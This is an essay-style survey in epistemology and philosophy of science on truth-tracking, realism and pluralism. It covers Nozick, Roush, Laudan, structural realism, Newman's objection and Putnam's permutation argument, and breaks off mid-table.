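# Whether tracking the truth requires access to a mind-independent ontology

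## What it means to track the truth, and what access would be

A belief tracks the truth when it depends on the facts, so that if the facts had been different, the belief would have been different too. Someone who looks out of the window before saying that it is raining tracks the rain, but someone who believes every morning that it is raining does not, even on the mornings when they are right. Philosophers have tried to state exact conditions for tracking, but the rough version is enough to explain why people rank some methods of forming beliefs above others, such as a blood test above a hunch.

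The ranking raises an old puzzle. The obvious way to grade a belief is to set it beside the world and see whether the two match. But anyone who tries this has to look at the world, and looking gives them a perception or a judgement, which is one more item in their own mind. Nobody gets to hold a belief up against the world as it is before anyone has perceived or described it. It is therefore unclear what entitles people to call one method better than another at finding truth. It is also unclear whether the ranking requires the world to have a single correct *ontology*, meaning an account of what things, properties and relations there are. (The word has a second use, for the set of concepts in which a particular mind or machine describes the world. Two people can have different ontologies in that sense and live on the same street.)

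### The comparison argument

The strict form of the puzzle is known as the comparison argument. Alberto Vanzo, in *Kant, Skepticism, and the Comparison Argument*, traces it from the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus to Dewey, Putnam and Davidson in the twentieth century, and sets out its steps. Suppose that truth is correspondence, an agreement between a belief and the part of reality it is about. Then knowing whether a belief is true means knowing whether it agrees with that part of reality. This requires comparing the two, which in turn requires reliable information about that part of reality. But all such information consists of further perceptions and judgements, which need checking just as much as the original belief. So nobody can know which beliefs are true.

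Kant's version appears in a logic handbook that a colleague compiled on his behalf. According to it, I can only ever judge "whether my cognition of the object agrees with my cognition of the object". The handbook compares this to a man in court who supports his statement by calling a witness nobody knows. The witness then tries to prove himself credible by insisting that the man who called him is honest.

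Philosophers have responded to this argument in different ways. Sextus accepted the conclusion. Putnam found it intolerable and gave up the premise that truth is correspondence. Berkeley thought the trouble came from assuming a mind-independent reality, because if minds in some sense construct the things they know, they can know those things without getting outside themselves. Vanzo argues that the mature Kant adopted a version of Berkeley's solution. Each of these responses means giving up a lot, so it is worth first checking what the argument establishes.

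### Three questions

The puzzle runs together questions that have separate answers:

1. Does a mind-independent ontology exist, a single account of what there is that is correct whatever anyone believes?
2. Can a believer track the truth without comparing beliefs with the world?
3. Can anyone recognise that a method tracks the truth?

A dog that barks only at strangers tracks whether a stranger is at the door, even if nobody has checked its record. So something can track the truth without anyone recognizing that it does. If the comparison argument works, nobody can tell which beliefs are true, but it gives no reason to think that beliefs don't depend on the facts. It also doesn't show whether there is one correct way to divide up the facts.

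### An independent world and an independent ontology

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) defines metaphysical realism as the thesis that the objects, properties and relations in the world exist independently of our thoughts about them or our perceptions of them. This combines the claim that there is a world whose condition does not depend on anyone's opinion with the claim that this world is already sorted into objects, properties and relations. One can accept the first claim and deny the second, which is roughly what pluralists do. They hold that several different ontologies describe the world equally well and that none of them is the correct one.

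Putnam's coin example shows how this could be. Ernie looks into his bag, sees three coins and nothing else, and reports three objects. Maxi also counts every combination of coins as an object, so she gets three single coins, three pairs and one trio, and reports seven. Eli Hirsch, a pluralist about such disputes, thinks the two use "there are" in different and equally good senses, and that a realist can accept this. Theodore Sider holds instead that one meaning of "there is" is the best one, and that anyone who denies that the world has a structure of its own gives up realism.

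Ernie and Maxi both track the contents of the bag, and we can see this without settling their dispute. If someone takes out a coin, Ernie's count drops from three to two and Maxi's drops from seven to three (two coins and one pair), so each belief changes when the bag does. Simple arithmetic converts one count into the other, and the example may not carry over to ontologies that are harder to translate. Still, it shows that tracking the truth does not always require knowing which ontology is right, or even that there is a right one.

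According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "mind-independent" here means independent of opinion, so the term does not rule out minds. If people have conscious experiences, and our descendants all come to dismiss such experiences as an illusion, our descendants will be wrong. A headache or the taste of an espresso can therefore be as mind-independent as a rock, even though the taste depends on the drinker's mind and expectations. Realism about something requires more than believing that it exists. Intuitionists in the philosophy of mathematics, for example, agree that numbers exist, but they are not realists about numbers because they take them to be mental constructions. A realist need not trust current science, since the world could be independent of us and quite unlike what physics describes.

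### Three kinds of access

"Access to the world" can mean several things, and a thermometer on a hospital ward is enough to tell them apart.

*Causal* access means that the world affects the believer or the instrument. The thermometer has this because the patient's heat expands the mercury. *Referential* access is the ability to speak or think of a thing. The nurse has this but the thermometer doesn't, since she can say that the patient has a fever and be right or wrong about it. *Comparative* access would be the ability to check a belief or a reading directly against the thing itself. Neither the thermometer nor the nurse can do this. The nurse can fetch a second thermometer or put a hand on the patient's forehead, but that only gives her another reading to compare with the first.

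The comparison argument is about comparative access only. A working thermometer has causal access and nothing else, and its readings still depend on the temperature. So for ordinary physical matters, at least, being affected in the right way is enough for tracking. (Mathematics is harder, because it is not clear that numbers affect anyone.)

Hasok Chang's *Inventing temperature* (2007) examines how scientists managed to assess thermometers without circular reasoning. Lecture notes from NYU explain the difficulty, which Chang calls the problem of nomic measurement. We want to measure a quantity X, the temperature, which we cannot observe, so we infer it from something we can observe, the height Y of a column of liquid, using a law X = f(Y). To test whether f is right, we would need values of both X and Y, but we need f to get X. The choice of f matters because thermometers filled with different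 liquids disagree. Mercury, alcohol and water thermometers agree at 0 and 100 degrees, but when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26.

At most one of those liquids can give the true temperature, and nobody could observe the temperature directly to find out which. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes how the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault handled this problem in the nineteenth century. He tested whether instruments of the same kind agreed with one another, and set aside the attempt to prove that one thermometer defined the true scale. His test can expose errors, because two thermometers that give different readings for the same bath cannot both be right. It can still miss an error that every instrument of a kind shares.

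Referential access has its own difficulty, which is to explain how words and thoughts come to be about mind-independent things at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the Representation Problem. Many realists answer that causal contact is part of the explanation, and that "water" refers to what it does partly because of the stuff that people who use the word have dealt with. But people also talk about things that have left them no evidence, such as whether Socrates sneezed in his sleep the night before he took the hemlock. Realists hold that he did or he didn't, and that we understand the question because we understand the words in it. Michael Dummett and other anti-realists ask what in anyone's use of such a sentence could show that they grasp a fact nobody could ever detect.

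### What makes a belief true, and how anyone tells

Bertrand Russell (1912), in *Truth and Falsehood*, insisted on keeping the question "What is truth?" apart from the question "What beliefs are true?". His example is the belief that Charles I died on the scaffold. A historical event makes this belief true, and no amount of examining the belief itself would reveal that it is true. If someone believes that Charles died in his bed, neither the vividness of the belief nor the care that went into it will help. Russell's conclusion is that beliefs depend on minds for their existence and not for their truth. (He allows an exception for beliefs about the future that the believer can bring about, such as catching a train.)

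This distinction seriously weakens the comparison argument. One step in that argument is that if truth is correspondence, then finding out whether a belief is true means finding out whether it corresponds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* contains a good counterexample to this kind of inference. Water is H2O, but people knew that the Nile contained water long before anyone had heard of hydrogen, and even a chemist can find out what is in a glass by tasting it. Similarly, truth could be correspondence even if nobody ever finds out what is true by inspecting a correspondence. Someone who sees the cat on the mat comes to believe that it is there without comparing the belief with anything.

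The argument also demands too much of knowledge. On the standard definitions, knowing something requires a true belief and a justification for it, but does not require knowing *that one knows* it. A sceptic will reply, with some reason, that this only moves the problem to what makes a justification good. But that is no longer a problem for correspondence in particular. If truth is coherence, a person has to find out whether a belief coheres with all of their other beliefs, and it is hard to see why that should be easier.

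There are four main accounts of what truth is. On the *correspondence* theory, a belief is true when it agrees with the facts, or with the portion of reality it is about. On the *coherence* theory, a belief is true when it fits into a suitable system of beliefs, which usually means that the rest of the system entails it or helps to explain it. *Pragmatists* explain truth through inquiry and practice. William James is often read as identifying the true with what is useful to believe, though Panu Raatikainen treats this reading with some caution in *Truth and Theories of Truth*. Charles Peirce spoke of the opinion that all who investigate are fated to agree on in the end. *Deflationists* think there is very little to explain about truth beyond the fact that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and likewise for every other sentence.

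Coherence shows how easily a test of truth can be treated as a definition of it. Russell granted that coherence is often an important test of truth but denied that truth consists in coherence, because a novelist with enough imagination could invent a past that fits everything we know and never happened. Brand Blanshard argued instead that coherence could not be the test of truth unless truth itself were coherence, since otherwise a perfectly coherent system might fail to match reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* points out that this argument works only if the test has to be infallible, since a good but fallible test can sometimes give the wrong result. The same entry also rejects a shorter argument for the coherence theory, which starts from the premise that we can never know that a belief corresponds to reality. Even if that were so, it would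 not follow that the belief fails to correspond.

Pragmatists would object to Russell's separation of the definition of truth from a criterion for it, which this section has used. Raatikainen notes that critics often accuse pragmatists of confusing the two, but that on the pragmatists' own view of concepts they are not distinct, because a concept consists in its connections with human practice and experience. Russell's separation therefore assumes something pragmatists deny. It is still plausible, and a pragmatist who rejects it needs to account for truths for which all the evidence has perished.

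An account of truth does not settle what exists. Deflationists reject the correspondence theory but are typically realists about the world. The idealist J. M. E. McTaggart accepted the correspondence theory, and an idealist can do so consistently by holding that minds constitute all the facts.

### World models and ground truth

A *world model* is an internal representation that a person or machine uses to predict and reason about its surroundings. A taxi driver's mental map of a city and a weather service's simulation are both world models. The driver can reach the station with a map that doesn't match the city in every respect, so getting there doesn't show how much of the map is correct.

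*Ground truth* is the set of correct answers against which someone scores a method's answers. A teacher's answer key is the simplest case. Doctors might sensibly use biopsies as the ground truth for judging how well a radiologist reads scans. But a biopsy result is itself a judgement, which a pathologist reached by looking at tissue through a microscope. Scoring against ground truth compares one set of answers with another that people have better reason to trust, and it gives nobody comparative access to the tumour. There were no better-trusted answers for checking the early thermometers, so Regnault had to rely on agreement between instruments.

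## The realist view that an independent world makes beliefs true

A house can be on fire while everyone inside believes it isn't. Realists start from errors like this. Whether "the house is on fire" is true depends on the state of the house, even if the whole human race agrees that there is no fire. If truth depended on opinion, it would be hard to explain how everyone could be wrong at once, or why people so often discover their errors through unpleasant surprises.

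Philosophers call whatever makes a belief true its *truthmaker*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, truthmaker theorists all agree that one truthmaker can make several beliefs true. Ernie counted three objects in the bag and Maxi counted seven. If they use "there are" in different senses, as Hirsch thinks, the same three coins can make both counts true. So a realist can hold that the world makes beliefs true without holding that there is only one correct ontology.

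The idea that truth is some kind of agreement with the world is also fairly popular among philosophers. According to the same encyclopedia entry, a 2009 survey of 99 leading departments found that 50.8% of respondents accepted or leaned towards the correspondence theory, 24.8% deflationism, and 6.9% an epistemic account, which ties truth to what people can know or justify.

None of this explains how anyone's beliefs come to follow the facts. Realists answer that the facts affect us, and would have affected us differently if they had been different.

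### Nozick's conditions

Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, gives the most widely discussed definition of tracking. (The text comes from a book he published in 1981.) Suppose that p is true and that someone believes it. Their belief tracks the truth when two further conditions hold:

- *Sensitivity*: if p were false, they would not believe p.
- *Adherence*: if p were true, they would believe p.

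Adherence requires more than a true belief, because the person must also be such that he would still believe p if things were slightly different and p were still true. Nozick illustrates this with an example from Gilbert Harman, in which a country's dictator has been killed. The newspapers print the story and then falsely deny it, and everyone who hears the denial stops believing the story. One person happens to miss the denial and goes on believing the truth. We hesitate to say that he knows, because he would have given up the belief if he had picked up a later edition.

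Nozick also considered a simpler condition, which requires only that the fact that p help cause the belief that p. He rejected it because of a case in which psychologists stimulate the brain of a man floating in a tank, making him believe that he is floating in a tank while someone stimulates his brain. The fact helps cause his belief, and the belief is even sensitive, since he wouldn't have it if he were not in the tank. But he doesn't know that he is there, because the psychologists could just as easily have made him believe that he was on a beach. So causal contact with a fact does not suffice for tracking it. The belief must also be caused in such a way that it would still match the fact if the fact or its circumstances changed.

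Whether a belief tracks the truth can depend on things the believer has never heard of. In one case Nozick discusses, Henry drives through the countryside, sees a barn and believes it is a barn. If the area is full of papier-mâché copies, his belief isn't sensitive, because there might easily have been a copy in that field and he would have taken it for a barn. If the only copies are in another country, he may well know from the same glance that it is a barn.

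Saul Kripke used a variant of this case against Nozick. Suppose that nobody can make a fake *red* barn, and that Peg is looking at a real red one in an area with fakes of other colours. Her belief that there is a red barn in front of her is sensitive, but her belief that there is a barn is not, because she could have been looking at a white fake. On Nozick's conditions she therefore seems to know that it is a red barn without knowing that it is a barn. (Nozick applied his conditions to a particular method of forming beliefs, and his defenders think that this removes the problem.)

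Nozick accepted a similar consequence about scepticism. On his account, you can know that there is a table in front of you, because if there were none, you would see that there was none. But you can't know that you aren't a brain in a vat, because if you were one, you would still believe that you weren't. Many philosophers found this unacceptable, because it means that you can know one thing, know that it implies another, and still be unable to know the second by inferring it from the first.

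### Probabilities, and a smoke alarm

Roush (2012), in *Sensitivity and Closure*, keeps Nozick's idea but states it in probabilities. A true belief that p tracks the truth when

P(believes p | p) > t, and

P(does not believe p | not p) > s.

The vertical bar means "given that". The second line means that the probability of believing p when p is false is low, less than 1 − s. Whoever judges the belief sets the thresholds according to how bad the errors would be. If missing a truth would be a serious error, t should be high, and if believing a falsehood would be a serious error, s should be high.

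Roush's main reason for the change is that Nozick's version requires us to pick out the situations most *similar* to the actual one, and similarity doesn't seem to be what matters. When you look at a tree, it might not have been there because landscapers had taken it away, or because a freak cosmic ray had vaporised it and now sat in its place looking exactly like a tree. The world with the cosmic ray is physically much more like ours, yet nobody thinks it threatens your knowledge, because it is so improbable. Roush's version weights every possibility by its probability, so the landscapers matter and the cosmic ray hardly does.

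A smoke alarm shows how the conditions work. In this invented example, 10,000 homes have alarms for 100 days, which makes a million home-days, and there is a fire on 100 of those home-days. The alarms sound in 97 of the 100 fires. Burnt toast or shower steam also sets off an alarm on 1% of the 999,900 home-days without a fire. An alarm has no beliefs, so "sounds" stands in for "believes that there is a fire". *Tracking the Evidence*, a discussion of Roush's theory, sets both thresholds at 0.95, and the table applies that standard to this alarm and three worse ones.

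| Alarm | Chance it sounds, given a fire | Chance it sounds, given no fire | Does it track fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.97 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Too sensitive | 0.99 | 0.08 | No, too many false alarms |
| Stuck on | 1 | 1 | No, it sounds whatever happens |
| Flat battery | 0 | 0 | No, it never sounds |

An alarm that is stuck on never misses a fire, and one with a flat battery never gives a false alarm, so both conditions are needed to rule out both alarms. *Tracking the Evidence* gives a human counterpart to the stuck alarm, someone who believes before a fair lottery that a particular ticket will lose, and would believe it even if the ticket were going to win. The belief is very probably true, but it doesn't track the truth. With real alarms, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. NIST, the American standards institute, describes the threshold of a conventional fire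 detector as a compromise between too many false alarms and missed fires.

A working smoke alarm has no concept of fire. In one common design, smoke particles enter a small chamber and weaken an electric current, which sets off the horn. The alarm tracks fire because fires make smoke. But it also tracks smoke, and it tracks the current even more closely, and nothing in the alarm makes fire, rather than smoke or the current, the thing it is about. We treat it as being about fire because fire can burn us. So the alarm can track what happens in the house without having any ontology.

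The alarms in the example sound 10,096 times, 97 times for a fire and 9,999 times for something else, so fewer than 1% of the soundings indicate a fire. Most activations of real alarms are also false or nuisance alarms, according to the U.S. Fire Administration's *Smart Smoke Alarm*. The chance that the alarm sounds given a fire is very different from the chance of a fire given that the alarm sounds, which also depends on how common fires are. For half of the soundings to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one day in 100 to about one in 10,000.

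### Knowing without knowing that the method is reliable

*Reliabilism* is the view that a belief counts as knowledge, or at least as justified, because it came about in a reliable way. In Alvin Goldman's version, reliability depends on how often the kind of process that produced the belief leads to true beliefs. The believer doesn't need to have any view about whether the process is reliable. A four-year-old can know by sight that there is a cat on the wall, even if she can't say anything sensible about how vision works.

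Philosophers call accounts like this *externalist*, because some of what makes a belief knowledge lies outside the believer's awareness. Roush's theory is externalist too, and she applies it even to mathematics. G. H. Hardy once remarked to the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan that the number of their taxi, 1729, was uninteresting. Ramanujan replied at once that it was the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). He was able to prove this later. Roush thinks that if knowledge requires proof, we have to deny that he knew it in the taxi.

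Mathematical truths create a difficulty for Roush because they could not have been false. The probability that someone disbelieves p given that p is false is undefined when p cannot be false. She therefore uses a different test for logical truths, based on how a person's beliefs respond to one another. Someone knows that q implies p if their belief that it does is true, and they are likely to believe p when they believe q and likely to lack the belief in q when they lack the belief in p. This test seems reasonable for logic, but it compares beliefs with other beliefs, so it won't help a realist who thinks numbers are independent objects and wants to know how we are connected to them.

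Goldman's and Roush's views can also conflict in ordinary cases. Suppose someone believes there is a fire whenever the alarm in the example sounds. Her beliefs satisfy Roush's conditions at a threshold of 0.95, but more than 99% of them are false, so Goldman would not call the process reliable. Roush can reply that anyone who minds false alarms this much should set a stricter threshold. That is a fair answer, but it means that whether somebody *knows* there is a fire depends partly on how much the person asking minds false alarms.

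Reliabilists also have trouble saying which process a belief came from. The four-year-old's method could be described as using her eyes, using them at dusk, using them from ten metres away, or using them through a dirty window, and these methods have different success rates. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this *generality problem* among the standard difficulties for reliabilism. Roush acknowledges that her own probabilities are not determinate until someone solves it.

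Inference is a problem for both views because errors accumulate. If a method must be right 90% of the time to count as reliable, and two steps are each right 92% of the time, together they may be right only about 85% of the time. Goldman and Roush both add a separate rule to deal with this. Under Roush's rule, you can know p either by tracking it or by deducing it from other things you know. Critics complained that this made some knowledge too easy to obtain, and she has since revised the rule to account for how potential error grows.

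### The map and the territory

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and rationality, has presented the realist view for a general audience. He compares beliefs to a map and reality to the territory. In his main example, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne then moves the marble to a box. Sally still believes that it is in the basket. Her belief is a pattern of activity in her brain, distinct from the marble, and it is false because the marble is in the box.

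Yudkowsky talks about reality as well as belief because his beliefs determine only what he predicts, and he needs a name for whatever determines the results of his experiments. Someone who is convinced that he can fly may step off a cliff expecting to be safe, but he will still fall.

His account of how a map comes to match the territory is causal. Light bounces off your untied shoelaces and enters your eye, the eye turns it into nerve signals, and your brain changes its belief about the laces. This is close to what Goldman and Nozick had already worked out, but he adds an explanation of why anyone needs the word "truth". A machine that lived alone could believe it was daytime, look out, see that it was night and correct itself without needing a general idea of truth. That idea becomes useful when you want to think about which methods produce accurate maps, because then you have to talk about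 beliefs matching reality in general.

Yudkowsky thinks a claim can be true even if no one can test it. Suppose a photon flies so far into an expanding universe that it can never affect us again. He thinks that it still exists and that the claim that it vanished when we lost contact with it is false, even though no experiment could ever tell the two claims apart. This is realism in the full sense, and it shows that a claim can be true even when we can't track its truth. We have good general reasons to think that photons don't vanish, but we would believe that this one still exists even if it had vanished.

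Yudkowsky also responds to the old objection that we can only compare beliefs with other beliefs. He grants that when you judge someone's belief to be true, you are comparing your own map of their map with your own map of the territory. But he argues that the map is still connected to the territory, because light from the shoelaces caused the belief about them.

Tracking is a relation between a belief and a fact, and it can hold whether or not anyone checks it. A smoke alarm, for example, sounds when there is a fire and usually stays silent when there isn't, even though neither it nor its owner compares the alarm's state with the fire.

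A sceptic can ask how we know that our own beliefs track anything. An externalist can reply that the belief "my eyes are reliable" may itself track the truth, and that if it does, we know that our eyes are reliable. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't show that our eyes are reliable. Suppose a man never checks for a fire, but writes "there was a fire, and the alarm detected it" whenever his alarm sounds. After a year the alarm has a perfect record, but the record is worthless because it would be the same if the alarm were broken. So reliabilists can explain how knowledge is possible if the world is roughly as we think it is, but they still have to explain what makes a good check on a method.

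### Whether the success of science supports realism

*Scientific* realism is the view that successful theories are at least roughly right about things we can't observe, such as electrons. Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument for it, the *no-miracles argument*, when he called realism "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". If electrons didn't exist, it would be an astonishing coincidence that physicists who assume they do keep making correct predictions.

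Some realists limit the argument to *novel* predictions, those the theory was not built to fit. The standard example comes from Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light. Siméon Poisson worked out that the theory predicted a bright spot in the middle of a small disc's shadow, which seemed absurd. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) describes an objection that Colin Howson, Peter Lipton, P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender have all raised. To infer that a successful theory is probably true, we need to know how common true theories are among the candidates, and nobody knows this. The problem is the same as with the smoke alarms. Even if 97% of true theories succeed and only 1% of false ones do, more than 99% of successful theories are false if true theories are as rare as fires. Magnus and Callender conclude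 that we should give up arguing about science as a whole and look at the evidence for particular theories. In *Tracking Truth* (2005), Roush similarly rejects both the traditional realist and the traditional anti-realist positions on scientific theories in favour of a piecemeal approach. So accepting that knowledge is tracking does not commit anyone to scientific realism.

Bas van Fraassen thinks we don't need to believe in electrons to accept the physics. In his view, accepting a theory only requires believing that it correctly describes what we can observe. We can take its claims about electrons literally and stay agnostic about whether they are true. This belief is weaker than the realist's but leads to the same predictions. Realists reply that it leaves the predictions unexplained.

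Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, tested the link between truth and success against history, and found that it fails in both directions. Some theories were about real things and did badly for a long time. The atomic theory of the eighteenth century was so unsuccessful that most chemists dropped it, and Wegener's theory of continental drift struggled for some thirty years. Other theories did well although the things they described do not exist. Laudan's list of these, which the realist philosopher Psillos reproduces, includes:

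- the crystalline spheres that were supposed to carry the planets
- the theory of medicine based on the four humours
- phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to give off
- caloric, a fluid that was supposed to be heat
- the vital force of physiology
- the optical ether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves.

Laudan thought that one could extend the list "ad nauseam". People have drawn two arguments from it. The first, the *pessimistic induction*, is that past theories were successful but turned out to be wrong about what there is, and ours are no different in kind, so ours will probably turn out to be wrong too. Several philosophers think this argument commits a fallacy about probabilities, much like the mistake in the no-miracles argument. The second argument doesn't rely on induction. If a theory could make successful novel predictions without being roughly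 true, as the ether theory seems to have done, then something other than truth can explain success. We may then not need truth to explain the success of today's theories either.

Some realists reply by counting only mature theories with novel predictions, which excludes the humours and the crystalline spheres but not the ether and caloric. Others argue that "ether" referred to whatever causes the phenomena of light, which we now call the electromagnetic field. Laudan objected that this makes reference trivial. By the same reasoning, Aristotle would have been referring to paths through curved spacetime when he discussed falling stones.

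Another prominent reply is to be a realist only about the parts of a theory that were responsible for its predictions. *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism* (2022) describes this as a search for the "success fueling" parts of false theories, and adds new historical cases that count against it. The reply also has an obvious weakness, since these parts are much easier to identify once we know which parts of the theory survived.

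Laudan attacks the confidence that we can infer from a theory's success what the world contains, not the existence of an independent world. He says explicitly that he doesn't dispute that theories are true or false, or that some of them are true, though we don't know which. His argument depends on this, since he needs it to be true that phlogiston does not exist, whatever eighteenth-century chemists believed.

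### Structural realism

In 1989 John Worrall proposed a way to accept both the no-miracles argument and the history. His main example is the move from Fresnel's theory of light to James Clerk Maxwell's. Fresnel thought light was a vibration in an elastic solid that filled all space. In Maxwell's theory light is a wave in the electromagnetic field, and later physicists dropped the solid altogether. But Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects carried over into Maxwell's theory.

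One of these equations covers light that vibrates at right angles to the plane in which it travels towards and away from the surface. Leaving aside a plus or minus sign, it says that

reflected amplitude / incoming amplitude = sin(i − r) / sin(i + r),

where i is the angle at which the light arrives and r is the angle at which it continues inside the glass, both measured from a line perpendicular to the surface. For ordinary glass and light arriving at 45 degrees, r is about 28 degrees. The ratio is then about 0.30, and since brightness goes with the square of the amplitude, the glass reflects about 9% of this light. For Fresnel the amplitude was the size of a movement in the ether, and for Maxwell it was the strength of a field. Both get 9%.

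Worrall's *structural realism* is the view that we should believe our best theories about the structure of the world, which their mathematics captures, but not about the nature of the things that have this structure. Fresnel was right about the structure of light, which explains why his predictions worked. But he was wrong about what light is, which leads us to expect that later physicists will replace our own picture of what there is.

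According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, chemists who believed in phlogiston held that burning, breathing and the rusting of metals were the same kind of process, and that smelting ore was the reverse. Lavoisier, who replaced phlogiston with oxygen, agreed. So the phlogiston chemists got an important set of relations right while being wrong about the substance involved. This is good evidence that people can track some facts with a badly mistaken ontology.

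### Newman's objection

Structural realism faces a problem older than Worrall's version of it. In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that science gives us knowledge only of the physical world's structure. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman replied in 1928 that this would be almost no knowledge at all, because any large enough collection of things has any structure you like.

Suppose we know only that a collection A has n members and that a relation R holds among them in a certain pattern. Let B be any other collection with n members.

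1. Since A and B have the same number of members, we can pair them off. Call the partner of x in B f(x).
2. Define a relation S on B as follows: f(x) has S to f(y) exactly when x has R to y.
3. S then holds among the members of B in the same pattern as R does among the members of A.

If Ann is the mother of Beth and Beth is the mother of Cleo, the three form a chain with two links. A salt cellar, the Moon and Napoleon also form such a chain under the relation S, which holds between the salt cellar and the Moon, between the Moon and Napoleon, and between nothing else. S may not seem like a real relation, but in set theory a relation is simply a set of pairs, and every such set exists. Saying just that some relation links three things in a chain therefore tells us only that there are three of them.

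The objection applies to modern structural realists who state their view with *Ramsey sentences*. A theory's Ramsey sentence replaces each term for something unobservable with "something". For example, "Decaying atoms make the counter click" becomes roughly "there is some kind of thing, and something that happens to it, that makes the counter click". In symbols, a theory Π(O, T) with observational terms O and theoretical terms T becomes ∃t Π(O, t). This seems to be just what structural realists want, since they can keep the theory's structure without claiming to know which unobservable things have that structure.

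Building on Newman's point, William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman showed in 1985 that if a theory is consistent and everything it implies about observations is true, then its Ramsey sentence is true as long as the world contains the right number of things. On this view, two theories that agree about all observations are equally true, so the structural realist believes little more than van Fraassen does.

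People often overstate this result. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) complains that some philosophers take Newman to have shown that a Ramsey sentence makes a claim only about how many things there are. That is wrong, because the sentence also requires the theory to fit the observations. The accurate version is that the number of things is all a Ramsey sentence adds *beyond* fitting the observations, which is still bad for the realist. (Putnam's model-theoretic argument turns similar reasoning against metaphysical realism.)

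Frigg and Votsis (2011), in a survey of structural realism, call Newman's objection the most notable one to the version that says we can *know* only structure. Defenders of this version have several replies. Worrall and Elie Zahar accept that a Ramsey sentence has only empirical content, but argue that this content, as they understand it, is rich enough for a kind of realism. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, argues that structural claims could be trivial in Newman's sense without being uninformative, and that they may be the most we can hope for. Neither reply helps realists much, because an empiricist could agree with most of it.

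Pierre Cruse points out that some terms apply to both observable and unobservable things, as do Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi. Tables are extended in space, and so are atoms. If "extended" keeps its ordinary meaning in the sentence, we can't satisfy the sentence with an arbitrary set of pairs. Demopoulos answers that the sentence still means only that the theory fits the observations and there are enough things.

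Melia and Saatsi also suggest limiting the claim to relations that are *natural* or causally significant, so that a made-up relation between the salt cellar and the Moon doesn't count. This deals with Newman's proof directly, and is probably most people's first reply to the objection. But the structural realist, who hoped to avoid claims about what the world is like beyond its structure, now has to say that some relations are the real ones, independently of how we describe the world. That is close to Sider's view that the world has a structure of its own, which pluralists deny.

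James Ladyman goes further and rejects the idea that a relation is just a set of pairs. On his *ontic* structural realism, theories capture *modal* structure, the facts about what depends on what and what would happen if things were different. Newton explained why the same side of the Moon always faces the Earth by the way the Earth's gravity acts on it. Physicists have since replaced Newton's theory of gravity but kept that explanation and its predictions about what would happen if the Moon were moving differently. The chain from the salt cellar to Napoleon has no such structure, since moving the salt cellar makes no difference to the Moon. An empiricist may well refuse to believe in such dependencies, but anyone who defines tracking as Nozick does already believes in some of them, because "if there were no fire, the alarm would not be sounding" is a claim about what would happen if things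 were different.

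## The case against a single correct description of the world

A realist can answer Newman by claiming that some relations are the natural ones, however anyone describes the world. Hilary Putnam came to reject claims of this kind. He had given the best-known argument for scientific realism, but in 1976 he turned against what he called *metaphysical realism* and began to defend *internal realism* instead. Sankey, in *Putnam's Internal Realism in Retrospect*, describes the position Putnam was attacking, which combines four claims:

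- The world consists of a fixed totality of objects that do not depend on our minds.
- There is exactly one true and complete description of the world.
- Truth is a correspondence between our words or thoughts and those objects.
- Even an ideal theory, one that passed every test we could put to it, might be false.

Putnam thought that nobody could be in a position to assert that the world has a single correct description, because that would require looking at human language and the world from outside both, from what he called a "God's Eye point of view". According to his internal realism, the world is divided into objects only when people apply a *conceptual scheme*, a way of sorting things into individuals and kinds, and truth is what they would be justified in believing under ideal conditions. Pluralists sometimes compare this with simultaneity in physics. Whether two flashes of lightning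 happen at the same time depends on a frame of reference, and there is no further question about whether they *really* do. Pluralists think that, similarly, there is no answer to what objects exist apart from some scheme for classifying them.

The complaint about a God's Eye view is much like the comparison argument and is no more convincing. Sankey replies that realists put forward their view as a hypothesis about their own situation, which they can do from inside it. Biologists already study how well other animals perceive their surroundings, and psychologists study how well people do. Sher, in *The model-theoretic argument*, makes a similar point about language. To say what makes a sentence true, you need a language that can describe both the sentence and the world. The logician Alfred Tarski showed how to build such languages, which are human languages like the ones they describe.

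Putnam's other arguments are harder to answer. They come from *model theory*, the branch of logic that studies how sentences can be true or false under different interpretations of their words. Button (2013), in *The Limits of Realism*, sorts them into two kinds. Putnam uses the *indeterminacy* arguments to try to show that if there is one way to make a theory true, there are many. He uses the *infallibilism* arguments to try to show that there is always some way to make an ideal theory true.

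### Shuffling the objects under the words

The simplest indeterminacy argument is the permutation argument. An interpretation *I* of a language starts from a *domain*, a collection of objects for the language to be about. It assigns an object to each name, a set of objects to each predicate such as "cat", and a set of ordered pairs to each relation word such as "on". A *permutation* π of the domain sends each object to an object in such a way that no two objects go to the same place and no place stays empty. We can use π to build a new interpretation *I\**:

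- For each name t, I\*(t) = π(I(t)).
- For each predicate F, I\*(F) = {π(x) : x is in I(F)}.
- For each relation word R, I\*(R) = {(π(x), π(y)) : (x, y) is in I(R)}.

Every sentence then has the same truth value under *I\** as under *I*. The proof is short:

1. "t is F" is true under *I* when I(t) is in I(F). Since π never sends two objects to the same place, this happens exactly when π(I(t)) is in the shuffled set, which is the condition for "t is F" to be true under *I\**. The same reasoning covers relations.
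2. The truth value of a sentence built with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth values of its parts, so it doesn't change either.
3. If some object x makes "something is F" true under *I*, then π(x) makes it true under *I\**. The reverse also holds, because every object is π(x) for some x. "Everything is F" works in the same way.

Suppose the domain contains just a cat a, a mat b and a teapot c, and that the cat is on the mat. Let π send a to b, b to c, and c to a.

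| | Intended interpretation | Shuffled interpretation |
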